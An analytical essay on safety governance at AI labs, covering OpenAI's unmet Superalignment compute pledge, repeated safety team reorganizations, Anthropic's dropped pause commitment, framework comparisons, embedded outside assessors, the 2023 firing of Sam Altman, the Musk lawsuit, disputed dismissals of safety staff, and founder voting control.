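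On July 5, 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The team hoped to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. The team would then run that system on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to control much smarter AI systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on this problem over the following four years.

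Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to a fifth. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Leaders routinely refused its requests for more chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

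In a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

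The figure depends on these four people's accounts, and some of them may also have spoken to Kahn. OpenAI has not published its budgets. It disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for work that made money, but that denial doesn't establish what share the team received.

### What the 20% could mean

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company grew. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year.

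Friar's capacity figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total capacity that two readings of the pledge would have required each year, assuming the company had secured 0.2 gigawatts, its capacity for 2023, by the time it made the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
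| 20% in total, spread as 5% a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

On the weaker reading, a team that received 1% to 2% in early 2024 might have got roughly what OpenAI had promised. But "secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the pledge larger. Old chips also reduce the team's share of computing power. If it had 2% of the chips and everyone else's were three times as fast, it would have only about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

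OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute", so alignment research elsewhere in the company could count toward the pledge. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on current models, so filters for ChatGPT could not count.

Murati's reported answer is the strongest evidence against the weaker reading, because if 1% or 2% had been enough, she could have said that OpenAI was keeping its promise. OpenAI very probably fell short of what most people took the announcement to mean, but the wording is too loose to prove it, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

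Growth is one possible motive. At roughly $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, giving up the full fifth of compute in 2023 could have looked like losing $400 million of $2 billion in sales. Internal politics is another possible cause. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

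The promise still helped OpenAI keep staff. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of the promise had already given OpenAI their work by the time they learned how much computing power they would get.

By August 2026, OpenAI had again promised more computing power, this time to study how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The promise came with no deadline or stated share of computing power, so it will be even harder to check than the one from 2023.

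### Safety teams formed, merged and dissolved

Superalignment was one of several safety teams at OpenAI that didn't last. Staff usually moved to other teams, so their work may have continued.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment team formed | Research on controlling future systems |
| Late 2023 | Preparedness team formed | Tests for catastrophic risks |
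| May 2024 | Superalignment disbanded | About 25 remaining staff moved to other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness disbanded | Most staff moved to other teams, and some projects to a new Mission Alignment team |
| By April 2025 | Preparedness work divided among several teams | The Safety Advisory Group took over governance |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment disbanded | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist |
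| July 2026 | Safety teams placed under a vice-president of research and safety | Mia Glaese took charge of both |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness work split by type of risk | Separate leaders took cyber, biology and AI self-improvement |

Preparedness also changed leaders often. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the team, to another research job in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led the team for about five months before moving to research on self-improving AI.

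The July 2026 merger gave Glaese responsibility for both safety and research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened. The memo is the clearest link between OpenAI's pace and its safety organization, though Chen did not mention a growth target.

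Later that month, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times. The company denied this and said the leaders for each type of risk all reported to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the two accounts describe the same new arrangement. They differ on whether a group whose members work in separate teams is still a team.

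### Lost authority or shared responsibility

There are good reasons to spread safety work across a company. Other staff can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while safety staff who sit with the engineers can find problems earlier. The separate Model Behavior team noticed that something was wrong with HH but couldn't stop it. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August 2026, days after splitting up the Preparedness work.

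The Preparedness team never had a veto. OpenAI's original framework gave it the technical work and had it report to the Safety Advisory Group, which could only advise. The split therefore changed who prepares the evidence more than who makes the final decision.

The people who prepare the evidence can strongly influence the decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping easily measured work separate from work that is hard to measure, but the merger under Glaese combined the two. She understands the safety work because she was head of alignment, but she now also has to keep research moving. Splitting up the assessments creates a different problem, since a model that is only moderately dangerous in each of two areas might be much more dangerous when someone combines its abilities in both.

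Shared responsibility also works only if the experts stay. Fortune reported that the departures Kokotajlo described in 2024 had cut the number of people working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. In 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

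Repeated reorganizations can also make promises harder to track, because someone who inherits some of an old team's projects may not know which public commitments came with them. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The evidence suggests that Superalignment lost authority, because leaders had been refusing the team's requests before they disbanded it. The evidence for AGI Readiness is less clear. Its head, Miles Brundage, left on good terms and described an orderly transfer of projects in the announcement reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The Preparedness split is too recent to judge, and the slowing of Astra counts in OpenAI's favor. A better test would be how often the new risk leaders ask for a delay and whether they get it.

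### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, this could create "a world that is less safe", because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do useful safety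 research.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world safer depends on how much the loss of its research and influence would raise the risk from other labs. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and everyone else's have a 10% chance, for a total of about 12%. A pause removes Anthropic's 2%. If the others' risk then rises to 13%, the pause has made the world less safe. If it rises only to 11%, the pause was worthwhile. Nobody can measure these numbers, and a company that earns money by continuing has an interest in believing that a pause would make the world less safe.

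Every careful lab can also make the same argument about the others. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Some of its commitments apply when it can be confident that competitors are taking similar precautions, but such confidence requires a way to check what they are doing. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report.

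Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such a study ended, a stronger model was available. One company might also be unable to implement some safeguards for future models on its own. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of protection against theft by state hackers as "currently not possible".

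This last reason is persuasive, because a promise to pause until the company achieves something impossible could mean stopping for good. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said it had rejected that option. Anthropic had also warned in the earlier policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

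Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to give up much growth to keep it. The company wrote that it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, of pausing while others raced ahead. The commitment did produce some real protections, including filters against help with biological weapons.

Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to list its safety goals publicly, grade itself on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also said it would try not to weaken goals just because it was failing to meet them. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. The number of revisions alone doesn't show whether the rules became weaker, since a company that is learning will also revise its rules.

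### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already tied its safeguards to its competitors' behavior ten months earlier. Under section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

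These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to use the clause quietly, and it isn't known to have used it. The clause also makes some sense, because blocking dangerous help in ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from another company's model.

The weakness is that the least careful company sets the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could in principle drop to 41 and still be more protective, although it would have to argue that this added little risk. That argument should be harder for a company with so many users. A flaw in ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion users, reaches 120 times as many people as the same flaw in a model with 10 million. As OpenAI grows to meet its targets, copying a small rival's standards becomes less reasonable.

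The same revision changed how OpenAI tests its models. The company wrote that it could now deploy better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". Chen gave a similar reason for reorganizing the safety teams in 2026. In both cases, OpenAI adapted its safety work to the pace of releases. Automated tests may be the right answer, but OpenAI did not discuss slowing releases in either explanation.

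OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. Its new framework allows the release of a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in political manipulation, out of the framework and into its other policies.

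Some experts praised the update's clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", pointing out that it had dropped its promise to test customized versions of its models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the safeguards against misuse for leaving it unclear how much assurance would be enough, which makes the rules hard to violate.

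OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. But in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework. The old version already required OpenAI to halt development until standards for Critical models existed.

Labs have also slipped on more routine promises, such as publishing safety reports. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI committed to publishing the results of its safety tests. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Obsolete notes that OpenAI had also launched Deep Research, which it did call a frontier model, weeks before publishing that product's report. Google had made similar commitments but still hadn't published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after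 launching it, and called that version experimental. Each company could defend a missing report by deciding that its commitments didn't cover the release.

### Twelve companies' frameworks

Whether these cases are unusual depends partly on what other labs have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the written frameworks of twelve AI companies using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion, then weighted the criteria to calculate an overall percentage.

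Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't result only from an impossible standard.

The largest gap was in risk governance, which covers risk culture, decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight and transparency. The median company scored 20%, while one that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. AI companies could adopt both measures without waiting for better science. Both are familiar in other industries, where they help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

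Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risks against competitors' risks, as OpenAI does in its clause, and that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. This wording makes it hard to predict what they would do or to show afterward that they had broken a promise.

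The study scored documents, not behavior, so it could miss good practices that a company never wrote down and give credit for written ones that the company ignores. The researchers focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. Their results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy about two months after the study appeared, removing the commitment to pause but adding regular risk reports and outside reviews.

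A company with a high score also has more promises it could break. A lab that makes 50 clear commitments and breaks five will look worse in the news than one that makes five vague commitments and breaks none. Counting broken promises therefore tends to penalize the companies that promise the most, and could lead them to promise less.

The law may add to this incentive. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. That is about ten minutes of sales at OpenAI's late 2026 revenue, so the fine itself is unlikely to change a launch decision. A public finding that the company had broken its own rules might matter more. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for meeting its legal duties and said its Preparedness Framework also covered practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).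 Some of its promises may therefore remain voluntary.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outsiders would have less need to score labs' documents if they could watch what the labs do. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that in some circumstances it would have independent experts review its risk reports with few or no redactions. Its models did not require such a review yet, but the company was already running trials.

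By October Anthropic had gone further, announcing in "An update on independent evaluators" that six people from METR, the nonprofit that had tested o3, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto publication. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The company admitted METR, along with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

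Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because bank examiners work for a government that can penalize a bank, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. An assessor who fears losing access might soften a report, though a lab that expelled an assessor after a critical finding would attract considerable suspicion.

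The assessors' usefulness will depend largely on what they are allowed to examine. To learn whether a sales target had shortened a lab's tests, they would need to see launch schedules, internal warnings and budgets, because testing the finished model would reveal little about this. An assessor with such access at OpenAI in 2023 could have found out within a few months how much computing power the Superalignment team was getting. Under the current terms, OpenAI might still be able to keep that figure out of the published report by calling it confidential.

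## Board disputes, court records and dismissals

An assessor might discover that a sales target had shortened a lab's tests, but changing the target takes someone with authority over the chief executive. At most companies, that is a board of directors answering to shareholders. But in 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI safe and beneficial. That November, the directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later.

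### The firing of Sam Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Altman on November 17, 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats. In its announcement, which Fortune (2023) reported the next day, the board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it but gave no example.

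Sutskever said in a sworn deposition in October 2025 that the three outside directors had asked him for evidence and that he had sent them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He wanted the board to fire Altman and had been considering the idea for at least a year, waiting until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends.

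Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the other people involved, and said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He also testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

### Candor, safety or personal conflict

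The directors' own explanation, that Altman was not candid with them, has the most support. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In video testimony played at a 2026 trial, she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause, according to Fortune (2026).

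These accounts are less independent than they look, because Toner's concerns grew partly out of what Sutskever told her, and much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati. Dario Amodei's private notes are more independent, since he left OpenAI almost three years before the firing. The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of the notes, and Tech Brew quotes his conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". But Amodei had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders and now runs its main competitor.

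Some people close to the events denied that the board fired Altman over a disagreement about safety and speed. Emmett Shear, whom the old board chose as interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm produced no written report, Tech Brew notes, so outsiders can't check how it reached these conclusions. The New York Times' *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up*, for which reporters interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and directors, does attribute the firing to worries about commercial pressure.

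In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the company's top lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. If this was true, Altman was dishonest about a safety check, which makes candor and safety hard to separate in this dispute. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo at a developer conference 11 days before the firing, so a deadline may have played a part, but that is a guess from the dates. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

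A chief executive who misreports safety checks is a problem even for directors who agree with him about speed, because they can't tell whether the checks are adequate. Lawfare argues that the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike in 2024 made it harder to dismiss the firing as ordinary corporate politics. The resignations show that people at the top of the company disagreed about safety, but they are weaker evidence of the board's motives six months earlier, since the failed firing may have contributed to the departures.

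There was also plenty of personal conflict. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a release and criticized OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Altman wanted her off the board, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her. In his memo, Sutskever also complained that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever therefore had a grievance of his own, though his claims could still be accurate.

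| Evidence | Lack of candor | Safety and speed | Personal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's announcement, 2023 | The stated reason, without examples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, 2024 | A loss of trust | Rejected as a cause | A breakdown in the relationship |
| Toner's podcast and testimony | Several examples | Inaccurate information about safety processes | Altman's attempt to remove her |
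| Sutskever's memo and deposition | The main accusation | A secondhand claim about GPT-4 Turbo | Rivalries among executives |

The directors most likely fired Altman because they had stopped believing him, partly because of what he told them about safety. Old quarrels probably made them more willing to act. None of this evidence links the firing to a growth target.

### How employees and Microsoft brought him back

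After firing Altman, the directors still needed employees to stay and work for his replacement. Employees owned shares, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The firing put the sale in doubt. On Monday, November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and the company also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned.

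The shares gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Suppose an employee's shares would bring her $2 million if the sale went ahead, and she thinks Altman's return would raise the chance of that from 30% to 90%. His return is then worth an expected $1.2 million to her, whatever she thinks of his honesty. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable, because they could sign the letter with little risk to their salaries.

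Many employees were motivated by admiration for Altman as well as by money. The directors refused to explain themselves, so even employees sympathetic to the board had nothing to weigh against that admiration. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many of those who signed had not wanted to work for Microsoft. The threat may therefore have been partly a bluff, but the board could not safely test it. Sutskever had badly misjudged the staff, expecting them not to feel strongly either way.

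Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that this could be consistent with the mission. The answer shocked people, but a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. The board couldn't really choose that outcome, though, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology. Altman and his staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which Sutskever opposed, but the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles.

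According to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), Nadella helped negotiate Altman's return amid fears that the company would split. Sutskever apologized, and he, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

OpenAI's growth had weakened the board, though the board's legal powers had not changed. As the company's value rose, employees stood to lose more from a decision that might slow it down, and a partner such as Microsoft would pay more to hire them. Employees and partners would also resist a board that wanted to cancel a launch or lower a revenue target, for the same reasons, though less than they would resist one that fired the chief executive.

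OpenAI has since rebuilt some of the formal checks. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, which Altman led at first. The committee began by making recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete. Altman left it that September, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker's investigation found Altman's allies had filled the board. The 2026 appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has publicly warned about losing control of AI, is some evidence against that.

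### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the sworn testimony about 2023 exists because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the lab's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original commitment to safety. Altman testified that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He also said Musk had wanted control, through a majority stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted it to pass to his children. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman also described his frustration with Musk's proposals for dividing the shares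 of a for-profit company. If Altman's account is right, both men had accepted early on that the mission required a business, and they fought over who would run it.

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, NPR's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk called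 the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) also reports that the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's conversion was proper or whether Musk's complaint was right, which supporters on both sides tend to forget.

The testimony is still more useful than most press accounts, because the witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers could challenge them. But the witnesses had interests of their own. Musk owned a competing lab, and Altman was defending himself and confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Sutskever's criticism is more credible because he had little to gain from attacking OpenAI's chief executive. He still owned shares in the company, which had gained value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

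### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of that summer's Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to examine it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company gave to reporters, a research leader praised their safety work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not disclosed what information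 it thinks they mishandled. It didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

The three replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in separate posts. The table combines their accounts from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Bot Mutiny.

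| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or anything in writing |
| Balesni | Keeping AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
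| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported her mistake within minutes |

They also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

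Most of the public evidence for Balesni's claim about motive is timing. All three had posted in September in favor of slowing AI development or about safety concerns, and two had just worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. But many other AI company employees had signed a public letter in July asking for a slowdown, and OpenAI isn't known to have dismissed anyone for signing it. OpenAI's silence about the details is also weak evidence, since employers often say little about dismissals. However, it could have given the three its reasons in writing, and Korbak says it didn't.

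Both sides may be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so a researcher could have broken a new rule by doing what managers had encouraged a month before. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. To find out, an outside reviewer would have to compare these cases with how the company treated product or sales staff who shared similar information with a customer.

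The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A colleague who knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs, two of them apparently over contact with outside evaluators, may decide to tell evaluators less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI admitted METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, which is good evidence that it was not trying to exclude METR entirely.

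### Earlier disputed dismissals

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

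*OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* (Landymore) implies in its headline that the firing and the executive's opposition were connected. Altman had announced the plan for adult mode in October 2025, the same month ChatGPT's managers set their goal of 5% more daily users, so the feature could well have mattered for growth. But a head of product policy will object to some launch in most years, so almost any dismissal of one would follow an objection. Readers cannot choose between the two accounts without seeing the discrimination complaint and the evidence behind it.

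In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo about the risk of spies stealing OpenAI's models, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Sutskever, so the failed attempt to fire Altman is another possible reason for his dismissal.

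If Aschenbrenner's account of the warning is accurate, the warning matters more than the dispute over why he lost his job. Directors meet a few times a year and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. They can't correct a misleading report if employees risk punishment for contacting them.

### Who controls Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Altman had no controlling block of shares in 2023, so his power came from the support of employees and investors. Founders at some other labs have voting control in addition to that kind of support.

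In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a split in control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven co-founders. The trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of that vote, so they lose whenever the founders vote together against them.

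Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of Anthropic's founders can't agree on a position, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. No single founder can therefore use it alone, but the founders can keep it while giving away nearly all their other shares.

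If Dario Amodei set a revenue target that the trust's directors thought was dangerous, they would have the votes on Anthropic's board to reject it or replace him. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few limited matters. They could therefore have a vote in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff had to threaten to resign to get their way. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be quite capable of resisting commercial pressure, but they would need expert advice to judge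 whether a model was safe.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of the shares but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. xAI was one too until it dropped that status in 2024.

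| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Could the board remove the chief executive against the founders' wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Yes on paper, but the attempt in 2023 failed |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | Yes, unless founders and employees overrule the trust |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Not for long, because he could replace the directors |
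| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Not for long, for the same reason |

### Founder control as a danger and as a shield

Founders with voting control can turn down money for safety reasons without asking shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this as the advantage of Anthropic's structure and the concentration of authority in a small group as its drawback.

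Investors have weakened a safety commitment before, if Amodei's notes are right. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. According to Tech Brew's account of the notes, Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was to preserve this promise, but as the deal closed he found that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a rival. A founder with full control could have refused to grant the veto, though OpenAI might then have lost the investment.

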